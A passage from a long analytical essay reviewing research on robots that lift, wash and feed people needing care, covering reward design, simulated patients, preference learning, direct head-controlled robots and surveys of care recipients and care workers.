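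The researchers also chose the path, drawing curves from bed to wheelchair and adjusting them by eye on a screen. These curves guide the robot only loosely. The guidance terms make up roughly 5 to 10 percent of the total reward, and later in training the robot departs from the curve when another route scores higher. This helps it find good lifts that nobody thought of, but it also means a developer couldn't protect a care recipient's wishes by drawing them into the path. If a woman who dreads falling asked to stay low over the bed, the robot could follow her route early in training and abandon it later.

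The task part of the reward gives credit for precise placement in the wheelchair and for the robot's return to its resting posture, and deducts 1,000 for nearly tipping over. An early version rewarded precision at every moment, so the robot rushed to the wheelchair to collect that reward for longer. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only improvement. None of the terms measures how hard the robot presses on the body or how far it bends the person's joints. The researchers' contact pairs rule out the worst lifts, but a lift that hurts the person can still earn the full reward.

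The team tested the real robot with a manikin that was 155 centimetres tall, weighed 15 kilograms and wore jeans and a jumper. They loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together to make it easier to handle. AIREC replayed movements from the simulation at a third of their original speed, without adjusting to how the manikin moved. It completed the transfer with the wheelchair in two different positions, but the same recording sometimes failed, and the paper gives no success rate. The robot's safety system often stopped it while it was lowering the manikin, because several joints were close to their limits. Such a stop could leave a real person hanging above the seat.

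AIREC cannot yet lift most adults because its limit is about 35 kilograms. According to Miller and colleagues, holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away would take about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but the present motors are rated at 220. They also consider touch sensors over the robot's whole body essential for safety and comfort in future versions.

### Random pushes and a tighter grip

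Some care recipients have spasms or tremors, so Miller and colleagues also trained the robot with a simulated person who moved unexpectedly. At each time step, the simulation had a one-in-ten chance of pushing the person's chest with a force of 300 to 500 newtons. Most of these pushes were stronger than the weight of the heaviest simulated body, which was 33 kilograms.

The robot learned to hold the person more tightly when its training included pushes. Its left hand, which had rested in the middle of the person's back without pushes, now wrapped over the left shoulder. The right hand moved in towards the chest, and the robot held the whole body closer to its own. The researchers had chosen the pushes but had not rewarded a tight grip. The robot learned to grip tightly because that was a good way to keep the body from slipping.

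This may be what somebody with strong spasms needs. But a person struggling to get free also pushes against the robot's arms, and a policy like this one could mistake the struggle for a spasm. Miller and colleagues did not simulate anyone trying to get away, so this is an inference from what the policy can sense, which is the position and speed of the five points on the body plus the robot's own posture, balance and motor forces. It receives no sound and no view of the person's face, and nothing in its training would lead it to loosen its grip on someone who was struggling.

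Letting go of her in mid-air would be worse. A good caregiver would keep hold of her and lower her back onto the bed. But the wheelchair is the only destination rewarded in AIREC's training, so even a robot that could tell refusal from involuntary movement would not have learned to put her anywhere else.

### Putting a weight on a preference

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, tried to put the care recipient's preferences into the formula. They built a free simulation in which robot arms scratch an itch, feed and dress people, and wash the right arm of somebody lying in bed. To the points for completing the task, they added a preference reward:

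$$r_H = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\,\omega_i\,C_i$$

Each $C_i$ is a penalty. The robot loses points for moving fast, for pressing anywhere except the place that needs help, and for pressing there with more than 10 newtons. It also loses points for spilling food or water, letting food enter the mouth too fast, pulling clothes against the body and applying high pressure with large tools. The switch $\alpha_i$ is 1 if a preference applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't, and $\omega_i$ is the preference's weight. Erickson and colleagues set the weights themselves, at 0.25 for speed, 0.05 for pressing too hard where help is needed and 1 for spilling, and they do not explain the values.

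The weights can determine which of two movements the robot learns. Suppose the robot can wipe an arm quickly and lightly or slowly and firmly, and the force penalty applies to every newton above 10. The speeds and forces below are invented, but the first pair of weights comes from Assistive Gym.

| | Quick, light wipe | Slow, firm wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
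| Force above the limit | 2 N | 5 N |
| Penalty with weights 0.25 (speed) and 0.05 (force) | 0.15 + 0.10 = **0.25** | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 |
| Penalty with weights 0.50 (speed) and 0.05 (force) | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.25 = **0.35** |

With the original weights, the robot learns the quick wipe. If the developer doubles the weight of the penalty on speed, it learns the slow one. A woman with thin skin might want the quick wipe, and a woman who is frightened by sudden movements might want the slow one. When researchers use one set of weights for everybody, they choose for both women without meeting either. Outsiders also have trouble spotting this choice, because each weight multiplies a quantity measured in a different unit. A weight of 1 on spilling and 0.05 on force doesn't mean that the researchers care twenty times as much about spilling.

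The seven penalties also leave out nakedness, touch without warning and carrying on after the person has said stop.

In a weighted sum, enough progress on the task can also make up for almost any discomfort. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, avoid this for some things by using hard limits, which their robot must never break, whatever it might gain. Developers set these in advance, for example on the distance between a knife and a person. The robot's software also derives soft limits from wishes the user states in ordinary language, such as keeping the view of the television clear, but the robot may override these when it has to. Letting people say what they want at the time is a clear improvement on fixed weights. But the developer still decides which limits are hard and which are soft, and if "stop" ended up among the soft limits, the robot could override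 it.

### Whose bodies the simulated patients have

In Assistive Gym, the simulated people are a man and a woman of average size. Each gets one limitation, chosen at random from tremor, weak joints and a reduced range of movement. This is a crude picture of disability, since a real person may have all three, and only on one side of the body.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022) came closer to actual care recipients in *RCareWorld*. They built six simulated people from clinical data on people with a brainstem stroke, cerebral palsy, left-side paralysis, and spinal cord injuries at three levels. The data include body measurements, muscle strength and two ranges of movement for each joint: how far the person can move it alone and how far someone else can move it. This information is useful for lifting someone's arm, but neither range shows where the movement starts to hurt. They also consulted occupational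 therapists, caregivers and care recipients about what the simulation should contain.

The tasks are less realistic than the bodies. In the "toileting" task, a robot lifts the lid of a toilet with nobody on or near it. In the bathing task, it wipes the upper arm of Natalia, a simulated woman with a spinal cord injury. The robot loses points for its distance from a target on her elbow and for the force it uses, and it succeeds if it reaches the elbow without pressing too hard.

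Ye and colleagues then tried the bathing policy on a real person with similar body measurements. They do not say whether this person was disabled. Before training, they set the permitted force to 0 to 20 newtons, the range this person found comfortable. The robot succeeded in four of five trials. The sample is tiny, but the test shows that developers can ask the person being bathed what range of force is comfortable and train the robot with it.

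For transfers, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, built a simulated person who moves. The robot had to help this person stand up from a chair or, in a second task, lift them from a seat and carry them. The simulated person's style of movement comes from recordings of six participants. The paper does not mention any of them having a disability. In the recordings of standing up, a second person played the robot by holding two sticks under the participant's armpits.

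The researchers varied the simulated person's strength, down to a quarter of the normal level, but used only two body sizes. To check that the person needed help, they stopped the robot partway through the lift, and the person failed to stand in all 60 trials. Training with weaker people also seemed to help. Robots trained with both strong and weak people succeeded in 95.7 percent of simulated tests, compared with 90.3 percent for robots trained only with full-strength people, although results varied enough between groups of tests that chance may explain part of the gap.

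Like the acted transfers in HHI-Assist, these movements are a weak guide to how somebody moves after a stroke. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people differ from patients. They tested the robot on only one real person, who was able-bodied, after training it further with five real demonstrations. The robot also doesn't directly control how hard it lifts.

### Patients who always cooperate

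Ban and colleagues describe the simulated care recipient as "actively cooperating". They trained this person by reinforcement learning too, with a reward of its own:

$$r = r_{\text{style}} + w_D\,r_{\text{diversity}} + w_G\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

The style term rewards movements that resemble the recordings, and the diversity term rewards different ways of doing the same task. For standing up, the goal term rewards the simulated person for raising their head, having their feet on the floor, touching the robot's arms and keeping their armpits close to those arms. A simulated person who leaned away from the robot would lose points, and training would remove the habit. The researchers then ran a scripted controller on this simulated person, kept only the successful attempts and trained the robot to copy them, so refusals were unlikely to get into the data.

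Erickson and colleagues also assume cooperation, on the grounds that people benefit from the help. In one version of Assistive Gym, the robot and the simulated person learn together and share a single reward, so the person has no preferences beyond those in the reward. The best robot washed the arm successfully in 24 percent of trials when the person held still and in 81 percent when the person helped. Similarly, in *Learning to Assist* (2026), a simulated helper and recipient train together and earn rewards for contact. In *CART-MPC*, the project on tying sling straps, the care recipient is passive.

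The simulations start with a person who is already cooperating. This is reasonable up to a point, because nobody can help a person to stand who won't lean forward. But in real care, someone has to establish that cooperation first, which *Monitoring the Mental State of Cooperativeness for Guiding an Elderly Person* (2021), a study of how caregivers help people out of chairs, calls the most challenging part. Caregivers talk to the person, push gently on their back and notice whether they go along with it.

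A few researchers have simulated less willing people. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, simulated a person with dementia who can become forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged while a robot talks them through a shopping task. The robot gets 50 points when the person completes a step, loses 10 when they skip it, and loses 5 for each moment they are angry. After five failed attempts, it has to move on. The researchers also decided that if the robot says something encouraging, such as "keep at it", an angry person has only a 5 percent chance of still being angry at the next moment.

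Yuan and colleagues call their probabilities simplifications, and little can go wrong when the task is a shopping list. The same assumptions would be dangerous in a bath. A robot trained on them would learn that anger is a brief obstacle that cheerful words remove, but a woman being bathed may be angry because she wants to get out.

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) went further and trained simulated people to make the robot fail. The simulated person earns points for lowering the robot's score and loses points for moving unnaturally. In an itch-scratching task, this exposed failures more effectively than deliberate attempts by a human expert. The method is good for finding where a robot breaks down, but it treats every drop in the score as a weakness of the robot. If someone moves her arm away because she has had enough,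 a developer who trained the robot to correct that weakness would make it better at scratching her against her wishes.

### What developers can say for simulation

Developers have strong reasons to train these robots in simulation. AIREC's early attempts included throwing people and carrying them by the ankles, and no real person should have to go through that. Erickson and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated attempts to train each policy. By comparison, Wu and colleagues cite a well-known robot dataset of about 130,000 demonstrations, mostly of ordinary manipulation, that took 17 months to collect. They add that collecting data for care tasks is also risky because the robot is in constant contact with people.

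Simulation can also include bodies that a laboratory might never find among its volunteers. Miller and colleagues varied the person's height from 115 to 180 centimetres, and AIREC still completed most transfers. But the simulated bodies weighed only 11 to 33 kilograms because the robot's motors are weak, and a real adult 155 centimetres tall who weighed 33 kilograms would be dangerously thin.

Building these scenes by hand used to take a lot of work, and AI models can now do much of it. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents short instructions such as "scratch a person's right forearm", and the agents produced 50 scenes without human help. They chose the person's body and posture, placed the furniture and the robot, and wrote the code for its movements. Other agents criticised the results by checking each scene against the instruction, so anything that the instruction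 left out, such as how to treat a sore elbow, was up to the models.

Wang and colleagues tested two of the resulting tasks on 12 volunteers aged 18 to 35. In the bathing task, the robot wiped the volunteers' backs and the backs of their legs, and reached 80 percent of the targets. The volunteers gave it a median rating of 5 out of 7 for how closely it had followed the written instruction, but the study did not measure comfort. In the scratching task, the robot, which had trained only on people who kept still, reached 79 percent of the targets on a still arm and 63 percent when the volunteer moved the arm partway through. The simulation had predicted 92 percent in both cases.

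The researchers' simulator can already make simulated people move, and the researchers suggest using this in training. Developers could simulate refusal just as safely. For AIREC, they could add a person who pulls away halfway through the lift, and reward the robot for lowering her back onto the bed. They would first need to learn how people who depend on this kind of care show that they want it to stop, and they won't learn that from motion capture of healthy volunteers.

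## How can a robot learn from the person it cares for?

A care recipient can teach a robot what she likes by comparing its actions, without having to demonstrate them. The robot lifts her in two ways and she says which she preferred. After several such choices, the developer's software can estimate how much she likes each kind of lift. This method, called preference learning from comparisons, suits people who cannot guide a robot's arm and would struggle to rate their comfort with a number, but who can tell which of two lifts was worse.

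### From choices to a reward

The standard formula goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each lift has a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely she is to choose one over the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Suppose a slow lift scores 2 and a fast lift scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the formula gives a 73 percent chance that she chooses the slow lift. With equal scores the chance is 50 percent, and with a gap of 3 the chance that she chooses the higher-scoring lift is 95 percent. The formula treats choices of the lower-scoring lift as noise, such as a moment's inattention.

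The software looks for the scores that make her choices most likely. If she chose the slow lift in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between the two lifts' scores is 1. Developers can describe each lift by a few features, such as speed and grip, and learn a weight for each feature, so they don't have to score every possible lift separately. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. The result is much like the weighted penalties in Assistive Gym, except that the care recipient's choices set the weights instead of the researchers'.

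The formula gives every option a single score, so it cannot describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) point out in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* that real preferences are often circular like this or depend on context. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet strongly dislike a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. A reward function that only added points for speed and points for silence would still choose that robot.

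### What a comparison costs

In intimate care, a robot that learns by asking a person to compare two movements has to touch her twice for every answer. Ten comparisons between two ways of lifting her take twenty lifts and may still not show which she prefers. If she chose the slow lift seven times, that could easily be luck, since someone with no preference would choose it at least that often 17 percent of the time.

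Developers can get by with fewer comparisons by offering options that differ clearly, since people answer almost at random when two options feel alike. This works when a robot is handing over a cup, but when it is washing someone, one of two clearly different pressures may hurt.

Another common approach is to offer the options whose comparison would be most informative. Dennler and colleagues show that, as the estimate improves, this approach keeps producing options the user finds mediocre, because those are the ones the software still cannot rank. Their own method picks options close to those the user has already ranked highly, but different enough to tell apart. Fourteen university students ranked the ways a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and the ways a small table-top robot expressed emotions. They liked the new method best of the three they tried. The study did not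 involve a robot arm pressing on anyone's skin, but the method would probably suit care recipients too, since most of what they experienced while teaching the robot would at least be tolerable.

Comparing a robot's behaviors is tiring even when the robot doesn't touch the person. Shankar and colleagues asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to compare videos of a robot working in a kitchen. There were 153 possible pairs, but the researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and participants completed only about 41. At that pace, comparing every pair would have taken almost two hours.

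### Saying it in words

The same ten people also gave their preferences by filling in a questionnaire, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and by describing what they thought of the robot in their own words, which took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Their descriptions ranged from 4 to 226 words. They found free description much less of a burden than comparisons, and less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. They rated it slightly worse than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, which the researchers attribute to one person who was exhausted after just doing the comparisons.

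The study makes a good case against exhaustive comparisons but a weaker one against a short questionnaire, which was faster and easy. Shankar and colleagues object that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every robot and every task. A questionnaire also limits people to what its author thought to ask.

To turn a comment into robot behaviour, a language model first sorts it into categories that occupational therapists use, such as the person's physical abilities, values and habits. It then writes rules with reasons. For example, the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when it approaches from the side, because the person felt crowded there. Finally, it converts the rules into decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting. The system does this ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults.

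The conversion from rules to code seems reliable. Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences and found every one correctly represented in the trees, and the second model was about 97 percent accurate at scoring faults that the researchers had planted. These checks don't show whether the rules reflect what the person meant, and the evidence for that is weaker. Participants reviewed the rules made from their own comments and mostly found them appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged them safe and faithful to what people had said. The researchers leave running the rules on a robot to future work.

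The therapists marked the system down slightly for not adjusting settings based on a diagnosis before the person had mentioned a problem. Making such changes early might sometimes prevent an accident, but it would also bring a professional's idea of good care back into rules that were supposed to come from the care recipient.

These participants resemble people who need intimate care more closely than the participants in most robot studies do. They averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard scale of independence in self-care and movement, so many of them probably have help with washing or transfers. But the study covered only the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announced what it was doing. The researchers deliberately left out feeding and handing objects over, and the robot touched nobody. They used videos because earlier research had found that people judge simple robot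 tasks much the same on screen as in person. It is plausible that this holds for a robot crossing a kitchen, but not for one lifting a person.

### When the arm touches several places at once

To wash the upper arm of someone lying in bed, a robot may have to reach across her so that its own arm rests on her belly and shoulder. If it eases off her shoulder, it may press harder into her belly. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a system that learns which part of the body to protect first.

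The researchers began with a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, of whom 49 reported a disability. Each person used a body outline divided into 37 regions to mark where they would accept a robot's touch for practical help, in an emergency and as a gesture of sympathy. They chose arms and hands most often, and the back when they imagined needing firmer support. Very few chose the buttocks or genitals. The researchers left out fingers and toes. Respondents imagined the robot from a sketch of a humanlike machine made of soft, inflated material.

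The researchers used the answers to set a starting limit on force for each body part b:

$$f^{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{\text{pain}}(b) \times S_b$$

Here $f^{\text{pain}}$ is the force at which contact starts to hurt, taken from earlier measurements, and $S_b$ is how often people chose that part, divided by how often they chose the most popular part. If a part starts to hurt at 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular part, its limit is 35 newtons.

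This is cautious, but it confuses whether someone wants a robot to touch her somewhere with how hard it may press there. Hardly anyone chose the buttocks, so the formula sets the limit there close to zero. A robot that kept to that limit could not clean a woman who has soiled herself, although she needs help there more than on her forearm. She may dislike the touch and still want it firm enough to clean her. The pooled answers are also weak evidence of what any one person wants, so the limits are only a starting point.

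During a wash, the system tries to keep the robot's hand on its planned path and to stay within a separate limit for each body part the robot touches. It ranks these goals and meets the first, then pursues the second using only movements that don't disturb the first, and so on down the list. A person does something similar when they hold a cup still while moving their elbow out of the way.

To find a good ranking, the researchers use a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, because a gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. The algorithm fills the ranking from the top, one position at a time, and calculates a value for each candidate a:

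$$\text{UCB}_a = \hat\theta_a^{\top} z + \alpha\sqrt{z^{\top}A_a^{-1}z}$$

In this formula, z describes the force on each body part, how far the hand is from its path and which positions in the ranking the algorithm has already filled. The first term is the expected reward from choosing a. The second is a bonus that shrinks with experience, so the algorithm still tries rankings it has rarely used. The reward goes up when the body part the person complained about is high in the ranking, and down when the robot exceeds a limit.

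Trying out rankings on a person's body could hurt her, so the robot does it in simulation. If she says her stomach hurts a bit, the software slightly lowers the limit for her belly and the arm withdraws to a safe position. The algorithm then tests rankings on a digital copy of her and the robot until it settles on one, and the wash resumes. In one set of measurements, this took 52 seconds on average and dropped to about 30 as the estimates improved.

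This could spare a care recipient a lot of unpleasant trial and error, but she still has to feel discomfort and say so before the software corrects a limit. The digital copy includes only the limits that the software has estimated so far. She also has to wait, half washed, while the software computes.

In a simulated bed bath, where the robot's arm touched seven parts of the body, the learned rankings led to fewer breaches of the force limits than either a fixed order or an order based on which limit the robot was exceeding most. The physical test involved eight people with no visible mobility limitations, who practised behaving as if they had them, then lay still while the robot wiped coffee grounds off an arm and a leg. Seven of the eight preferred the learned rankings. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 4.82, compared with 4.65 for the alternative, and cleaning 3.06, compared with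 2.53.

The paper does not indicate that anyone the robot touched needed care. Half of the survey respondents reported a disability, but the paper does not say how many of them have help with bathing or transfers, and their answers were about a soft robot shown in a drawing. Madan and colleagues intend to use the system with people who have limited mobility once its sensing and planning are more reliable.

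### What high ratings show

Both methods scored above 4.6 for comfort, which left the eight volunteers little room to show a difference. An earlier bathing robot from the same laboratory scored just as high. In *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm washed, rinsed and dried the forearms of twelve people lying in bed. Eleven had no mobility limitations and averaged 24 years old. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years.

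The robot holds a sponge mounted on springs. It washes with long, firm strokes and pats the skin dry, as caregiving guidance recommends. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera help it distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin. The researchers trained the software on water at about 20°C, well below skin temperature, which makes wet patches stand out in a thermal image. Many people prefer a warm wash, but water close to skin temperature would be harder for the thermal camera to detect.

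Comfort averaged 4.83 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.58. If each person gave one whole-number rating, eleven must have given a 5 and one a 3, the neutral score. A developer would want to know whether the 3 came from one of the eleven healthy volunteers or from the one person who needs care, but the average doesn't show this.

The comments of the participant with multiple sclerosis are more useful than the average. Soap and water left under the arm, where the robot couldn't reach, bothered this participant most. They also wanted it to clean between fingers and toes. Most of the study's questions concerned force, consistency and how well the robot covered the target area, and a robot could do well on all of these while leaving the underside of somebody's arm sticky.

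Before the main trials, the researchers adjusted the force once for anyone who found it uncomfortable. They acknowledged that people might change their minds during a wash and proposed that robots keep adapting, which PrioriTouch now does. Later robots have also reached the back and legs, but only on young volunteers and a manikin, and testing with people who need care has not expanded to match.

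It is also unclear how well people can tell whether a robot is following their wishes. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested this in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* with thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 39. Robot arms brought an empty spoon to their mouths, put a shoe on them and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move, how often it should speak and one task-specific setting. The robot then did the task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed their choices and the other deliberately did not. In the third, neither run did.

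Participants correctly identified what had happened in 72 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. They had most trouble when neither run used their preferences. Although the researchers had warned them that this might happen, some picked a run anyway and later explained that they had expected one to use their preferences.

The finding about pleasantness is weaker. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot was using their preferences. Agreement averaged 4.0 out of 5 when one of the runs had used their preferences and 3.3 when neither had. The statement is leading, and it presupposes that participants could tell when the robot was using their preferences.

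Canal and colleagues left out people who need care because the experiment might have caused care home residents stress or raised false hopes, and because participants had to understand its purpose. They suggest repeating it with disabled people who have full cognitive capacity. Until then, their result is a reason not to rely only on asking care recipients. Someone who has told a robot to be gentle may assume that it is, so developers should also check the forces the robot recorded against her request.

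### What answers leave out

Preferences change with the situation. In *SPARCS*, Madan, Jenamani and colleagues (2022) describe Natalia, a woman with a spinal cord injury who needs help with eating. She wants to move her head as little as possible while watching television. When friends are at the table, she wants the robot to bring each bite to a fixed position on her right so that it doesn't interrupt the conversation. *PrioriTouch* lists posture, clothing and tiredness as other factors, and pain surely belongs with them.

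The usual mathematics handles this badly. After each answer, the software updates its belief about her weights, w, like this:

$$\text{new belief}(w) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w) \times \text{old belief}(w)$$

The update assumes w stays the same, so an answer from last winter counts as much as one from today. If a woman has chosen a firm wash on fifty evenings and her skin is sore on the fifty-first, asking for a gentle wash that night will hardly change the estimate. She needs a way to say "gently tonight" that takes effect at once without changing her usual setting.

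Her answers may also reflect her circumstances as much as the quality of the wash. If the only alternative to the robot is an hour's wait for a caregiver, she may give any wash a 5 out of gratitude. She may worry that the care home will take the robot away if she complains, or that staff will think her difficult. Experiments on students can't detect this, because a student loses nothing by giving a 2. She may also answer with somebody else's needs in mind. Madan and colleagues interviewed a man they call Morgan, who is quadriplegic and cannot speak. He knows how exhausting his care is for his partner, and would like to do some of it himself, partly to spare her. Someone in his position might choose the quicker of two washes for his partner's sake, and the software would record the choice as his own preference.

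Comparisons avoid some of this, since a person can choose between two washes without criticising either. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores, so lifts that score 2 and 1 produce the same choices as lifts that score −8 and −9. A robot that only asks "this one or that one?" can learn which lift she prefers without finding out that she hates both. Adding "neither" as an answer would be a simple improvement.

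Some people cannot answer in the ways these systems need. PrioriTouch relies on spoken complaints. Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type, and warn that for people with severe speech problems, speech recognition errors could carry through into the rules. They suggest that later versions could use cameras to look for facial signs of discomfort. Comparisons also require the person to remember the first lift while judging the second, which may be impossible with advanced dementia. A relative could answer instead, but might not judge the person's preferences accurately.

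Some people who cannot speak can still show what they want through gestures. Henry Evans, the man with quadriplegia who called robots the best hope for independence, winks his left eye to ask someone to scratch an itch and rolls his eyes upwards to ask for a letter board, according to Stanford Magazine's *I Was Trapped in My Own Body*. A care recipient described in *SPARCS* turns towards the helper when they want a bite of food and opens their mouth when they are ready for it. The researchers demonstrated a robot that waited for both signals, with somebody acting as the care recipient. Washing and lifting have no equally obvious gestures, so the person and the developer would have to agree on some.

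### Steering the robot oneself

Evans has spent years on an approach in which he controls the robot himself, so it needs no model of his preferences. He founded the Robots for Humanity project with Steve Cousins, then head of the robot maker Willow Garage. In the project's early work, Evans used a PR2, a wheeled, two-armed robot about the size of a person, to shave and to scratch itches. Robohub called the PR2's $400,000 price unrealistic for scratching a nose.

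*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes a way to control the PR2 through an ordinary web browser. The user sees through the robot's camera and needs only a cursor and one button, so the interface works with whatever they already use to get online, such as a head tracker, an eye tracker or voice commands. Red marks on the screen show where the robot is touching something. While designing the interface, the researchers met weekly by video with Evans and his wife Jane, his main caregiver.

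Fifteen first-time users with severe impairments in both arms then controlled a PR2 in Atlanta through the system, many from their homes around the United States. Twelve completed a simulated self-care task. Evans, already an expert, had the robot at home for seven days and used it for self-care and household jobs, including some the researchers had not planned. Grice and Kemp concluded that people could benefit without much automation, but that errors and slowness still needed to be reduced.

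In August 2023, Evans spent another week with a smaller robot called Stretch, as Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Independence in the Home*. A head-worn sensor measured how far he tilted or turned his head, and the robot moved faster the further he tilted or turned it. He used a mouse button under his left thumb to switch between driving the robot, moving its arm and working its gripper. In one task he used the robot to pull a blanket down below his knees, pick up a tissue, wipe his face and throw the tissue away. He got faster over the week.

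Evans also suggested fixing the sensor to a chin strap of the kind sold to stop snoring, because it would stay in place during spasms and left nothing at the back of the head to lie on. The strap turned out to reduce drooling too. Asking people to rate caps and headbands would be unlikely to produce this idea. Evans and the researchers also revised the button clicks twice during the week.

Direct control lets Evans change his mind at any moment, which is a large advantage over learned preferences. If he brings his head back to within ten degrees of where it started, the robot stops. Nobody has to infer what he wants from a flinch or a score. FacingDisability's *Students Invent Freedom Robot for People with Paralysis* quotes him as wanting to manipulate his surroundings "according to my will". The article puts the price of a Stretch at about $25,000.

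The robot can still do some of the work. In a mode called Driver Assistance, the software treats the object nearest the gripper as the one Evans wants and lines the gripper up with it, while he controls the rest. This saved him time and effort, and he still felt in control. A washing robot could divide the work similarly, with the person choosing where and when it washes and the software limiting the force.

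But a transfer is very different from scratching, shaving or wiping one's own face. In their studies with care recipients and caregivers for *SPARCS*, Madan and colleagues found that joystick control might fail in dressing and bathing, for instance because a shirt over someone's head hides the joystick. Evans's head sensor would have a worse problem in a lift, because it measures the tilt of his head. If a robot tipped him backwards, the sensor would register that as a command. Direct control also takes effort that not everybody wants to make. Natalia prefers the robot to feed her without instructions, and other care recipients wanted to take over only for the last, precise part of picking up food. Someone with dementia may not be able to control the robot at all.

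Even Evans depends on other people to use his robot. On *People Stories / Henry and Jane*, a page published by Stretch's maker, Hello Robot, he recalls having to "bother" his caregivers whenever he had an itch. He adds that they won't set up a robot unless it makes their lives easier too.

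## Where do care recipients, care workers and institutions want different things?

Care recipients and care workers often agree that robots should take on heavy or risky physical work. They differ more over what a robot should do first, whose orders it should follow and how to use the time it saves. Institutions, at least in Japan, buy many more devices that monitor residents than devices that lift them. The evidence is limited because few researchers have asked both groups the same question, and hardly anyone they asked had ever been washed or lifted by a robot.

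### What two Korean surveys found

In September 2026, researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over, all living in the community, about "physical AI", meaning AI that senses its surroundings and moves in them. Respondents most wanted help with emergencies and safety, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Safety checks during bathing and bathroom use came first, at 32.7 percent, followed by getting to the bathroom at night and problems caused by memory loss, such as wandering or leaving the gas on, at 30.8 percent each.

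In August and September, the same institute surveyed 115 nursing-home workers, who put mobility and transfers first. They also rated this work the most burdensome, at 72.3 points out of 100. In a separate survey, workers with pain or muscle and joint disorders preferred robots that would reduce their physical strain, for example by turning people in bed or helping to bathe them.

The older people and the workers were talking about different care, so their answers don't show that older people want a robot to watch over them while workers want one that lifts. Many of the older people probably get out of bed on their own, so they had little reason to ask for a lifting machine. A nursing-home resident who waits half an hour every morning for a caregiver and a hoist might put transfers first. Workers most often chose a robot that walks alongside people to prevent falls (39.1 percent), which is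 close to what the older people wanted.

The samples are also small. In a group of 104, 32.7 percent is 34 people and 30.8 percent is 32, so the top two wishes were only two people apart. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The surveys suggest that workers want help with the tasks that hurt them. They don't show whether workers would accept a rougher lift for the resident to protect their own backs, since neither survey seems to have included that question.

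The older people's biggest worry was that the technology would be hard to use (41.3 percent). They also worried about robots touching their bodies (31.7 percent) and that fewer people would come to see them (29.8 percent). The figure for touch is hard to interpret because it could reflect fear of injury, embarrassment or dislike of the thought of cold plastic. Also, a person who washes herself would be comparing a robot's touch with no touch at all, whereas a care recipient would be comparing it with a caregiver's.

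### A person's hands or a machine's

In June 2020, researchers put a similar choice to 1,273 people in the United States, aged 18 to 92. Participants imagined that they had suddenly needed nursing care and moved into a home. About half were told that a human was responsible for the ward, and the rest that a robot was. Everyone read one scene in which this caregiver helped them with personal hygiene and another in which the caregiver brought a glass of water and urged them to drink. They rated, from 0 to 6, how comfortable they would feel.

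| | Human caregiver | Robot caregiver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with personal hygiene | 3.93 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| A glass of water | 4.84 | 4.06 | 0.78 |

People preferred the human to the robot in both scenes, but by a smaller margin for washing than for the glass of water. The researchers had expected the robot to do especially badly at washing. One possible reason for the result is that people feel less shame with a robot, because it does not see their body the way a human caregiver does. Earlier studies had found that some people could imagine a robot for personal care or even preferred one, and the caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* also thought that a machine could be less invasive. The shame explanation is still a guess, because the experiment did not ask people for their reasons.

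The 114 participants who said they already needed nursing care were about equally comfortable with the robot and the human in both scenes, while everyone else preferred the human. They were still more comfortable with the robot than the others were after the researchers controlled for age, gender and general attitudes to robots. If this is right, healthy volunteers are a poor guide to whether care recipients would accept a robot, because they are more likely to reject it.

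This result warrants caution. The study split 114 people between the human and the robot, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Eighty-four of the participants were men, although most nursing-home residents are women. The paid online survey used a single yes-or-no question to determine whether participants needed care. All participants also imagined a robot that could do a caregiver's job, and no existing robot can do that.

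People who have tried a real robot sound less enthusiastic about being washed by one. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, Sørensen (2025) reports on nine people aged 27 to 78 who tried a humanoid called EVE in a mock home. A hidden operator made the robot seem autonomous in one part of the test, while participants knew a person was steering it in the other. They valued EVE for practical jobs but not for personal care, and were generally positive about needing human caregivers less. They preferred automation but accepted remote control for some tasks.

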